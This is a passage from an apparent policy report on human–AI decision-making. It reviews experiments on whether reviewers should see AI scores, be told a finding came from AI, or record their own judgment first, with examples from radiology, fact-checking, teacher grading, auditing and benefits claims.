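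The figure of 4.5 points is only a rough guide, because it comes from multiplying averages from very different tasks. Berger and colleagues' direct estimates of accuracy imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the net gain was about 3 points. An agency should use a large enough sample of its own cases. With 500 cases and the average rates above, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.7 points either way, if the cases are independent.

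The test also treats all errors alike, though wrongly refusing rent money to an honest claimant may be worse than paying a small fraud. An agency can count the two kinds of error separately and weight each by how much harm it does. Another limit is that reviewers must commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer, which may make them more reluctant to accept it than if they had seen it from the start. The test also can't detect whether they put less effort into that first judgment. If the agency plans to show the score as soon as a reviewer opens the file, a better test is to hide it on a random half of claims and compare the decisions.

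### Showing, blurring and hiding in a fact-checking experiment

An agency can show every score, some scores, or none. It can also replace scores with rough categories or let the model decide some cases alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a method for comparing such policies without running an experiment on each one, and tested it on people who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true.

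The AI gives each statement a probability x of being true. The method relies on V(x), the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. At x = 0.5, where the AI's estimate favors neither answer, V was 0.62, because people had some knowledge of their own and could search the web. If the AI decided alone and its probabilities were well calibrated, its chance of being right would be x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

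Without the scores, people can't tell high-scoring cases from low-scoring ones and know only the average. Suppose half the statements have a score of 0.24 and half have a score of 0.81. People who see the scores judge about 73% of the first group and 79% of the second correctly, or 76% overall. People who don't see the scores know only that about 52% of statements are true. At that value V is about 0.63, so they judge about 63% correctly. Hiding the scores in this example would lower accuracy by 13 percentage points.

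The cost arises because V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve. For two equally common scores, this can be written as:

V((x₁ + x₂) / 2) ≤ (V(x₁) + V(x₂)) / 2

The left side is accuracy when people know only the average score, and the right side is accuracy when they see each score. If V is convex everywhere, showing the exact score is at least as good as hiding or blurring it on any case a person decides. Blackwell's and Good's result implies that a rational person's V is convex, as long as the person's own evidence is independent of the AI's once the truth is fixed. Real people's V may not be convex. For example, if people stopped checking as soon as the AI leaned slightly one way, their accuracy could dip at those scores, and hiding those scores could help.

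Agarwal and colleagues estimated V in July 2024 from 1,501 American adults, who each judged 30 statements shown with a score from GPT-4o, then a leading model. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer. V was approximately convex. But when the AI was confident, with a score below 0.33 or above 0.69, people who saw the score were less accurate than the AI alone. In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

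| Who decides | What the person sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | The AI's score | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three levels of score | 72.5% |
| People decide every case | No score, only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's score | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No score, only the share of true statements among the rest | 74.7% |

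When people decided every case, hiding the score lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, a statistically significant drop. When the AI decided the confident cases, hiding the score from the people who judged the rest lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which chance could easily explain. V was nearly flat over the middle scores left to people, so knowing that a score was 0.60 helped a person hardly more than knowing only the average. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so people improved accuracy on the uncertain cases, but they reduced it by more when they made the final decision on the confident ones.

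Showing one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact score. An agency that worries about officials fixating on the difference between 0.81 and 0.84 could show only "low", "uncertain" or "high" and probably lose little. (In the experiment each level appeared as a number, the average score of the cases in it, so the result does not directly cover verbal labels.)

Reduced effort was a minor problem. People who saw scores used outside sources less and worked faster, with effort falling by 9% to 11% across three measures, but the quality of their own evidence barely declined. The main problem was that they were overconfident in that evidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, against 0.1 for correcting how much weight people gave the AI. Hiding the score does not correct the overconfidence, and it removes the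 one thing that might have reduced it.

The method made hiding the score look slightly worse than it was. It predicted 67.3% accuracy for people who decided every case without a score, but they achieved 68.9%, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people. The participants were members of the public judging politically neutral statements, and professionals may respond differently.

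Whether this result applies to the benefits agency depends on which claims reach its officials. In the experiment, hiding the AI's output did almost no harm under a policy that first removed the most confident cases from human review. The fraud pipeline removes only low-scoring claims, so officials review a claim scored at 0.98 in the same queue as one scored at 0.51. Hiding those scores could make decisions worse if officials would otherwise use the difference well. An agency that may not let a model refuse claims also cannot copy the experiment by automating decisions on high-scoring claims.

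When people decide every case, hiding the AI's output lowers accuracy more if the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, with web access. They estimated that people who saw Sol's scores would be right 83.0% of the time. People who saw no scores were right 68.9% of the time, so hiding Sol's output would lower accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. If it decided the confident cases and people decided the other 13.9% of statements, accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's. If people learned to trust Sol more, showing its scores would help more than estimated.

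### Why radiologists did not gain on average

The radiology experiment mentioned earlier, in which AI predictions did not improve performance on average, suggests the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

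The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' assessments and the AI's by 18%, but on average brought their assessments no closer to the specialists'. Seeing the clinical history brought them 4% closer. The predictions had no average benefit because they helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, and harmed those who were already confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

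To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their estimates:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × own log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence can be added. A rational radiologist would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1). The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The researchers proved that this error alone could not have done harm. The harm came because the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, when both came from the same X-ray.

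Suppose that half of all patients have a condition, and that a radiologist and the AI each put one patient's chance of having it at 70% because of the same shadow on the lung. The combined estimate should still be 70%, because there is only one shadow. Someone who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and gets 84%.

The same mistake can also lead a radiologist to change their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. If the AI usually gives 60% to patients with a shadow like the one the radiologist has already noticed, the radiologist should lower their estimate. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap between what they and the AI have seen would raise it, because 30% is above the 10% average. In about 22% of readings, ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the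 wrong direction, and in those readings seeing the AI's prediction moved their estimates about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' answer.

The overlap between the evidence available to people and to the AI may explain much of the difference between the two experiments' results. In the fact-checking study, the AI relied on what it had learned in training while people could search the web, and their assessments were only weakly correlated. In the radiology study, the radiologists and the AI examined the same image. This suggests that an agency has more reason to hide a score based on documents the official is about to read than one based on records the official will never see. The participants also differed in expertise. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may judge their own ability well but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be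 more open to it. Neither study varied overlap or expertise separately, so both explanations are tentative.

Middling scores were of little use in the experiments. Hiding them did almost no harm in fact-checking, and showing them did harm in radiology. The best policy that Agarwal and colleagues found for radiology gave most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Even when they assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, the policy involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's prediction. A hospital that must have a radiologist read every scan could instead show only confident predictions. Radiologists would soon realise that a missing prediction meant an uncertain one, but they would learn less from that than from seeing the number.

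### What staged errors can and cannot show

The case for hiding AI output has often relied on a more dramatic result, the drop in accuracy described earlier from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Moderately experienced radiologists were correct 81.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong, a drop nearly as large as that of beginners. But the study did not include a comparison with radiologists working without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported. Hiding the output would have removed the right suggestions along with the wrong ones, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would have improved accuracy.

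Whether hiding the AI's suggestions would have helped depends on how often they are wrong. The inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. If they would have scored 70% on their own, seeing the suggestions would help them as long as fewer than about 16% were wrong. The very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% and 45.5%, so under the same assumption their limit would be about 33%. In the test set, 30% of suggestions were wrong, so the same display could help a senior radiologist and harm a junior one. The limits would shift if the radiologists' unaided scores were not 70%.

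In a later experiment, *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The absence of a flag misled the readers, so hiding only the AI's positive flags would not have solved the problem. The researchers deliberately included more AI errors than readers would meet in practice, so the result is informative about missed cancers but not about the overall balance of benefit and harm.

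Evidence from working clinics is more favourable to AI support. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with two human readers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was the same. The trial changed the whole reading process, cutting the reading workload by 44%, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from showing radiologists the AI's output. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the errors seen in laboratory studies outweigh the benefits of AI support in a well-run programme.

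### When hiding is a poor choice

Urgent cases are the clearest example of how hiding the AI's output could delay care. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial, at four comprehensive stroke centres, of software that looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the treatment team by group message. Among the 243 patients treated, the software led to clot removal starting about 11 minutes earlier. The trial was not designed to measure whether patients recovered better, but brain tissue dies quickly without blood, and hiding the alert would leave the scan in the ordinary queue. A hospital might hide the suspected diagnosis and still mark the scan as urgent, but the mark alone would largely reveal it.

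Hiding also makes little sense when a reviewer can check a flag at a glance and will not get another chance to look. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible growth on the screen while the doctor is still examining that part of the bowel. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. A doctor who saw the mark only after recording an independent judgment might have to repeat the procedure.

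Reviewers who perform near chance on their own have little independent judgment for blinding to protect. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes and were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be right and the person wrong in about 43% of cases, and the person right and the AI wrong in about 7%. Seeing the AI's answers would then improve people's accuracy even if they gave way every time the AI was wrong, provided they also gave way more than about 16% of the time when it was right. This was also the only dataset in which some forms of AI advice, accompanied by explanations, beat a method that kept human and AI judgments separate and asked another person, who in this case was also guessing, to settle disagreements.

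## Deciding whether to tell reviewers that a finding came from AI

An organisation that shows its reviewers a finding, such as a mark on a school exercise or a box drawn around a shadow on a scan, must still decide whether to say that an AI made it. A reviewer who already knows how accurate such findings are should not need the source label. Several research teams have tested whether professionals respond to the label anyway, by showing everyone the same finding and varying only its stated source. In some experiments people deferred to the AI more than to a human colleague, and in others they trusted it less.

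### Teachers correcting wrong marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with a list stating which of its five answers were correct. For about half of the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

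fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 in either case. When the mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 if teachers believed a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they believed an AI had. On average, then, teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. When the mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain.

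The paper's headline figure is that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 22%. This comes from a statistical model that adjusts for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The model estimates that the gap grew by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22% (roughly 8% to 36%) of the 1.39-point gap under the human label. The raw averages show a smaller difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. Adjustment is legitimate, but the raw difference is also a fair estimate because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

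On either estimate, the label mattered less than the wrong mark. Teachers corrected about half of the three-point error whichever source they were told the mark came from, even though the list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out. No group graded without seeing a mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring.

The contrast between harsh and lenient marks is less certain than the result for harsh marks. The interval for lenient marks, −0.63 to 0.41, is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues did find a significant difference between the two when they analysed them together. However, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the public version of the plan they registered before the experiment, describes 600 participants in two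 groups, AI and human, and doesn't divide errors into harsh and lenient.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was concentrated among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap. Teachers rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.0 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5, so enthusiasm for AI grading is not an obvious explanation.

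### Radiologists told who read the scan first

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they told second readers whether the first reading came from a radiologist or from AI. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each made first readings, drawing boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then reviewed every woman's mammograms with a first reader's boxes in view, and could accept or dismiss those boxes or add their own.

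For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether a woman's first reading came from the AI or from a radiologist. Separately, they randomly chose whether to disclose the source. The boxes looked the same whether they came from the AI or a radiologist.

Second readers corrected first-reader errors in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). These percentages match 84 and 60 of the 440 readings in each condition, including the many in which the first reader had made no mistake, so they are not the share of errors corrected. A table in the paper that counts each breast separately shows that second readers corrected 213 of 446 first-reader errors (48%) across both conditions.

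The paper's abstract attributes the improvement to disclosing "that R1 was AI", where R1 is the first reader. But the results section compares all readings whose source was disclosed with all those whose source was concealed, whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist. The experiment therefore supports disclosing the source, but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI label. Learning that a reading came from a human colleague might also have prompted reviewers to look more closely.

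The abstract also makes the AI seem a better first reader than it was. It gives the AI's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy as 85.2%, 79.5% and 80.8%, but according to the results section, these figures describe the final decisions after a radiologist had reviewed the AI's work. The AI alone scored 83.6%, 71.5% and 74.0%. The human first readers averaged 84.3% sensitivity and 84.5% specificity, so they missed about as many cancers as the AI but raised far fewer false alarms. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, since the first readers' accuracy rates imply about 365 errors but the table lists 446. One author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

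Despite these reservations, the experiment suggests that disclosure helped. It raised the odds of a correct final decision by 42% (interval 14% to 78%), after adjustment for breast density and for whether the first reader was an AI. There was little sign that disclosure made second readers dismiss cancers that the AI had found. They did so seven times with the source disclosed and six times with it concealed.

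Sossavi and colleagues also found that when the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI rather than a human. The researchers attribute this mainly to false alarms, which radiologists are trained to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. Even when the researchers concealed the source, second readers may have known that a box around an obvious calcium deposit probably came from the AI. If so, the experiment understates the effect of disclosure, because the concealed condition was not fully blind.

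### Doctors and auditors who discounted AI

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give a computer's advice less weight than equally good human advice. In a 2009 experiment by Önkal and colleagues, the same stock forecast influenced people more when they believed it came from a person. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues studied this tendency in auditing, where firms were building AI systems to do work they had previously given to human valuation specialists.

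The working paper *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 170 audit seniors assessed how much money a bank had set aside for loans it might not recover. Evidence from the auditors' own firm suggested that the bank had set aside too little, and so was overstating its income. Some auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's valuation group, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The researchers used the same words to describe accuracy and reliability in both cases. They also varied whether the bank had made its own estimate by applying market data uniformly or by relying on its loan officers' judgment.

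Auditors gave less weight to the AI's evidence when the bank's method looked systematic. When the bank had relied on its staff's judgment, whether the evidence came from AI made no clear difference. The published version, *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), reports that auditors who received the AI's evidence proposed smaller corrections to the bank's figures, particularly when the bank had used relatively objective inputs. An audit firm therefore risks accepting a client's figures because the method looks systematic, even if the client chose the data that went into it. The experiment dates from before auditors had everyday experience of capable AI, so it is better evidence that a label can matter than of how auditors would respond today.

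Danish doctors still discounted AI in late 2025. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 primary care physicians six written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again. For some, the result came from a dipstick urine test they used routinely, and for others from an AI tool that drew on the patient's medical records and the current dipstick result. The study therefore compared AI with a familiar physical test, not with a human adviser.

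The physicians read that both had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. These figures determine how far a result should move an estimate:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the result if the patient has an infection, divided by the chance of getting it if they don't. It is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2, for a positive result, and 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, for a negative one. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence, and should move a physician who starts at 50% down to 25%, while a positive result should move them up to 67%.

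A dipstick result moved physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. An AI result moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly responded to the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians changed their estimate by less than three points in most cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

The physicians seem to have known how to read a dipstick result, since they gave more weight to a negative than to a positive. They gave the AI's positive results about the weight the formula implies, but treated its negative results as no stronger than its positive ones. In the example above, that would mean stopping at 33% instead of 25%. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, so underweighting the AI's negative results led to more treatment of patients who were less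 likely to need it.

Doubts about the AI's stated accuracy do not easily explain this. Before the experiment, physicians estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50% on average, both lower than the figures Huang and colleagues then gave them for the AI. Physicians also probably weren't carefully discounting the AI's result for drawing on patient details they had already considered, since they made little allowance for overlap even when told about it. Later in the experiment, Huang and colleagues showed physicians an AI result together with a dipstick result. Those who read that the AI had already used the dipstick responded almost as strongly to the pair as those who read that the two were independent.

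### The panels in the Stockholm screening trial

The ScreenTrustCAD trial, at a hospital in Stockholm, provides evidence from real patients, but it did not vary whether reviewers knew that a finding came from AI. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports that two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' opinions. If any of them flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it as a panel and decided whether to recall the woman. The panel could see the AI's score for the examination, its outline of each suspicious area and its score for each area.

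*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis of 54,991 women by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, compared what happened to scans that different readers had flagged. The last column of the table is calculated from its counts.

| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
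| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 97 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) | 283 |

Panels recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged the mammogram as when only the AI had, but found fewer than half as many cancers. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* quotes the researchers as saying that this "suggests a differential reliance on decision support", meaning that panels trusted colleagues more than the AI.

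The label is only one possible cause, because scans flagged only by the AI differed in other ways from scans flagged only by a radiologist. Two radiologists had already passed each AI-flagged scan, whereas only one had passed each of the others. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two radiologists had passed a scan made panels less likely to act on the flag. Panels could react this way to the radiologists' opinions even if they thought highly of the AI. The scans may also have looked different. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' caution that the AI may have picked up signs less obvious to a radiologist. A randomised test would show panels the same scan with the same marks and vary only who had supposedly made them.

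The high share of cancers among AI-flagged women whom panels recalled doesn't prove that panels recalled too few of them. A panel that recalls only the most suspicious 4.6% of scans will usually find cancer in a larger share of its recalls than one that recalls 14.2%, even if the two panels review similar scans. But selectivity can't explain why panels found more cancers from fewer recalls. The AI's flags must have included more cancers that a panel could confirm. Panels did not recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. To tell whether panels were too strict, the researchers need to know how many of these women later developed cancer, which they plan to examine once enough time has passed.

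Panels appear to have made a different mistake with scans that both radiologists had flagged and the AI had passed. They recalled 360 of these women and found nine cancers. The AI's all-clear probably deserved more weight than the panels gave it, although it is reasonable to take two suspicious radiologists seriously.

### Why the same label has different effects

The direction of the error seems to matter, but not consistently. Teachers were more likely to leave an AI's harsh mark in place, while the Stockholm panels usually dismissed alarms that only the AI had raised. Danish doctors gave too little weight to the AI's reassuring results. One of the researchers in the grading study told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness as competence but don't give leniency the same benefit of the doubt. That could explain the grading result, but by itself it would predict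 that radiologists defer to AI alarms.

Other evidence from mammography suggests that they often do not. The British experiment described earlier showed that radiologists can be misled when an AI fails to flag a cancer, but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a study in which they coped well with false alarms. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* advise vendors to concentrate on reducing the number of cancers their software misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms themselves. These findings concern AI output as a whole, and do not show whether the same boxes, or their absence, would have affected radiologists differently if they had believed the assessment came from a colleague.

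Reviewers' beliefs about an AI's typical mistakes offer a better explanation of the contrast between the teachers and the French radiologists. Sossavi's second readers practised on ten sample cases and read a page about the AI's performance and common failures, so when they learned that a box came from the AI, they had some idea what might be wrong with it. Goulas's teachers had only a general impression of AI. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies differed in many other ways, and neither compared informed reviewers with uninformed ones. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, have registered a trial to test whether context and explanations help teachers distinguish good AI advice from bad.

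The Danish doctors who used the AI also differed in their beliefs from those who ignored it. Doctors who recognised that the tool used more data than they had were more likely to respond to its results, while those who were sceptical of it, or troubled by how little they could see of its workings, were less likely to. The two groups practised medicine and prescribed in otherwise similar ways, although the doctors who responded tended to work in clinics that used more technology. How an organisation describes its AI may therefore matter as much as whether it uses the word "AI". Gies College of Business (2025) reports that two of the researchers from the audit experiment later found that how adaptable a firm says its algorithm is affects how far auditors rely on it.

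The third explanation is accountability. A radiologist on the Stockholm panel who dismissed a colleague's flag was overruling a person, perhaps one they would have to face the next day. Dismissing the AI's flag carried no such cost. An auditor who relies on a valuation specialist can also point to a named expert if the figure turns out to be wrong. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers how responsible the first grader seemed, and calculated that these ratings accounted for nearly half of the AI label's effect on harsh marks. They attributed an even larger part, 73%, to how able the grader seemed. (The two overlap, because the researchers estimated them separately.)

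That calculation is weak support for either explanation. Teachers rated the grader after choosing a mark, so those who had left the 5 in place may have given higher ratings to justify doing so. The paper also contradicts itself, because it interprets the calculation as showing that the AI label made the grader of a harsh mark seem more competent, but its descriptive results show that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios. None of the experiments varied who would answer for a mistake, so accountability remains a reasonable guess about why people treat the sources differently.

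### When the label helps and when it distracts

A source label is useful if findings from different sources deserve different amounts of trust and the reviewer can't see this from the findings themselves. Sossavi's first readers provide an example. A flag's likelihood ratio is its source's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity:

- AI: 0.836 / 0.285 = 2.9
- radiologists: 0.843 / 0.155 = 5.4

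If 1% of scans showed cancer, a scan flagged by the AI would have about a 3% chance of showing cancer, and one flagged by a radiologist about a 5% chance. A second reader who doesn't know the source has to treat both flags alike, and so will trust the AI's flags too much and the radiologist's too little. Knowing the source matters less for scans without a flag, because the AI and the radiologists missed similar shares of cancers.

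In Stockholm, a flag from the AI alone led to a confirmed cancer about twice as often as a flag from one radiologist alone. The label "AI" should therefore have made reviewers more doubtful of a flag in the French experiment and more willing to act on one in Stockholm. Reviewers can't know which case they are in unless someone has measured the system's accuracy. An organisation that uses the label should tell them how often the system's flags are right and which mistakes it tends to make, as Sossavi and colleagues did. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help reviewers decide which findings to doubt.

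Accurate figures may not be enough, however. The doctors in Huang's study and the auditors in Commerford's received the same description of reliability for the AI and the other source, and still gave the AI's evidence less weight, at least in some conditions. If an organisation knows that its AI's findings are as reliable as those from its other sources, the label can only distract reviewers and is better left out. It is also better left out if reviewers can easily check a finding themselves. The teachers in Goulas's study had the correct answers in front of them, so the source of the mark had no bearing on what the exercise deserved.

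Hurried reviewers may be especially likely to use the label as a shortcut. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence specificity and auditors’ heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists*, argue that auditors are more likely to rely on whether the source is human when they are not thinking hard about the evidence. An official with 40 claims to clear in a morning might dismiss or accept a note just because it came from software. Leaving out the label would remove that shortcut, but the official would still need time to read the file.

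A source label can also tell reviewers what evidence a finding is based on, which might keep them from counting that evidence twice, as Agarwal's radiologists did. But Huang's doctors received a clear explanation of what the AI result was based on and still counted the dipstick result twice. They were more likely to prescribe after seeing a positive AI result alongside a positive dipstick than after seeing an equally informative AI result alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers could combine several pieces of evidence into one result without showing them separately, or design AI tools to provide only information that doctors don't already have. The first option leaves doctors with nothing to double-count but makes the result harder to check.

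Leaving out the label achieves little if reviewers can guess the source. If officials at a benefits agency know that every warning comes from a model, deleting the words "according to the AI" hides nothing. If some warnings come from a model and others from staff, the agency would have to present them in the same form. Sossavi's team did this by reducing every finding to a plain box. Written warnings are harder to disguise, because a colleague's note might mention a phone call with the landlord, while the model's might include a probability to two decimal places. Rewriting both in a standard format would hide the difference, but might also remove details that an official needs.

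An agency that is unsure whether to label findings as coming from AI can test the label on past cases with known outcomes. It would show the same findings to all its reviewers and name the source on a random half. It should count both the errors that reviewers correct and the correct findings they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything the AI produced would correct all its false alarms. It should also count false alarms and missed problems separately, in case the label affects them differently. In Sossavi's experiment, disclosure led to corrections in 24 more readings and to one more dismissal of a cancer that the AI had found.

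For such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 13.6% and 19.1%, an agency would need about 700 independent readings in each condition, compared with 440 in Sossavi's experiment. Whether or not the agency tells reviewers the source of each finding, it should record the source for the system overseer. The Stockholm researchers could not have discovered that panels treated AI flags differently if the hospital hadn't recorded the source of each flag.

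## Getting the reviewer's own judgment before the AI's

An organisation that uses a model alongside human reviewers must choose when, if ever, the reviewers see its output. The official reviewing the benefit claim could see the score on opening the file, after recording a decision, or not at all, in which case a rule would combine the two judgments. The choice affects how hard the official has to think and what the agency can later learn about the official and the model.

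### What the reviewer meets on screen

If the AI's output appears from the start, the official opens the claim and sees the tenancy agreement, the bank details and the score of 0.62 together, then approves or declines. The official makes only one decision, so there is no initial judgment for the software to lock. The software should log the score as displayed and the model version, because an updated model may score the same claim differently. But nobody can tell from the log what the official would have decided without the score.

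Delayed reveal takes two screens. On the first, the official sees the file without the score and enters a decision, ideally with a probability or a confidence rating. After the official submits it, the second screen shows the score, and the official enters a final decision. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used this procedure. Participants made a choice, rated their confidence, and received either advice or the message "No advice available". They then saw the question again with their first choice filled in, and could confirm or change it. Filling in the first choice saves time, but it also makes keeping that choice easier than changing it. An agency that wants officials to reconsider the case could leave the form blank.

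The software has to lock the first answer before it reveals the score, and store the final answer separately. Otherwise a hurried official could look at the score and then enter a matching "first" judgment. Locking achieves little if the first answer is only a placeholder. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each X-ray, on a form that began with every finding marked "no" and 0% likely. About three-quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%, and the researchers could not tell how many of those the radiologists had considered. A form that starts empty avoids this problem. The log should also record the time spent on each screen, to help identify officials who rush through the first one.

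The reviewer's judgment can also influence the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), some physicians diagnosed a written case, then pasted the case and their answers into a customised version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time. When the AI answered without seeing a physician's diagnoses, its list overlapped completely with a physician's in only 3% of matched cases. An AI that has seen the official's verdict is no longer giving an independent second opinion, so the agency should run the model first and hide its output until the official has recorded a judgment.

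Under full separation, the official decides the case without ever seeing the model's score. The software compares the official's decision with the model's, closes the case if they agree, and otherwise applies a rule, such as sending the file to a second official, who doesn't see the score either. Neither official sees the other's decision. The comparison requires a yes or no from the model, so the agency must set the score threshold in advance. The log should record every answer and which one settled the case.

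### Whether committing first improves decisions

In a study by Fogliato's team, 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars read X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's confidence in each finding from the start, with a red triangle beside any finding at 60% or above. The other eight made provisional diagnoses, then pressed a button to reveal the same information.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed it more closely, reporting 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% under delayed reveal. The clearest sign of anchoring came from findings near the 60% confidence threshold for showing a triangle. Confidences of 59% and 60% are almost the same evidence, but crossing the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by 24 percentage points when the triangle was visible from the start, and by 11 points when it appeared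 later.

The closer agreement hardly improved accuracy, which was 91% with the AI visible from the start and 90% with delayed reveal. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which they expected experts to agree. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw it from the start were correct 96% of the time, and those who saw it later were correct 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. With so few participants, the experiment could not have reliably detected differences this small.

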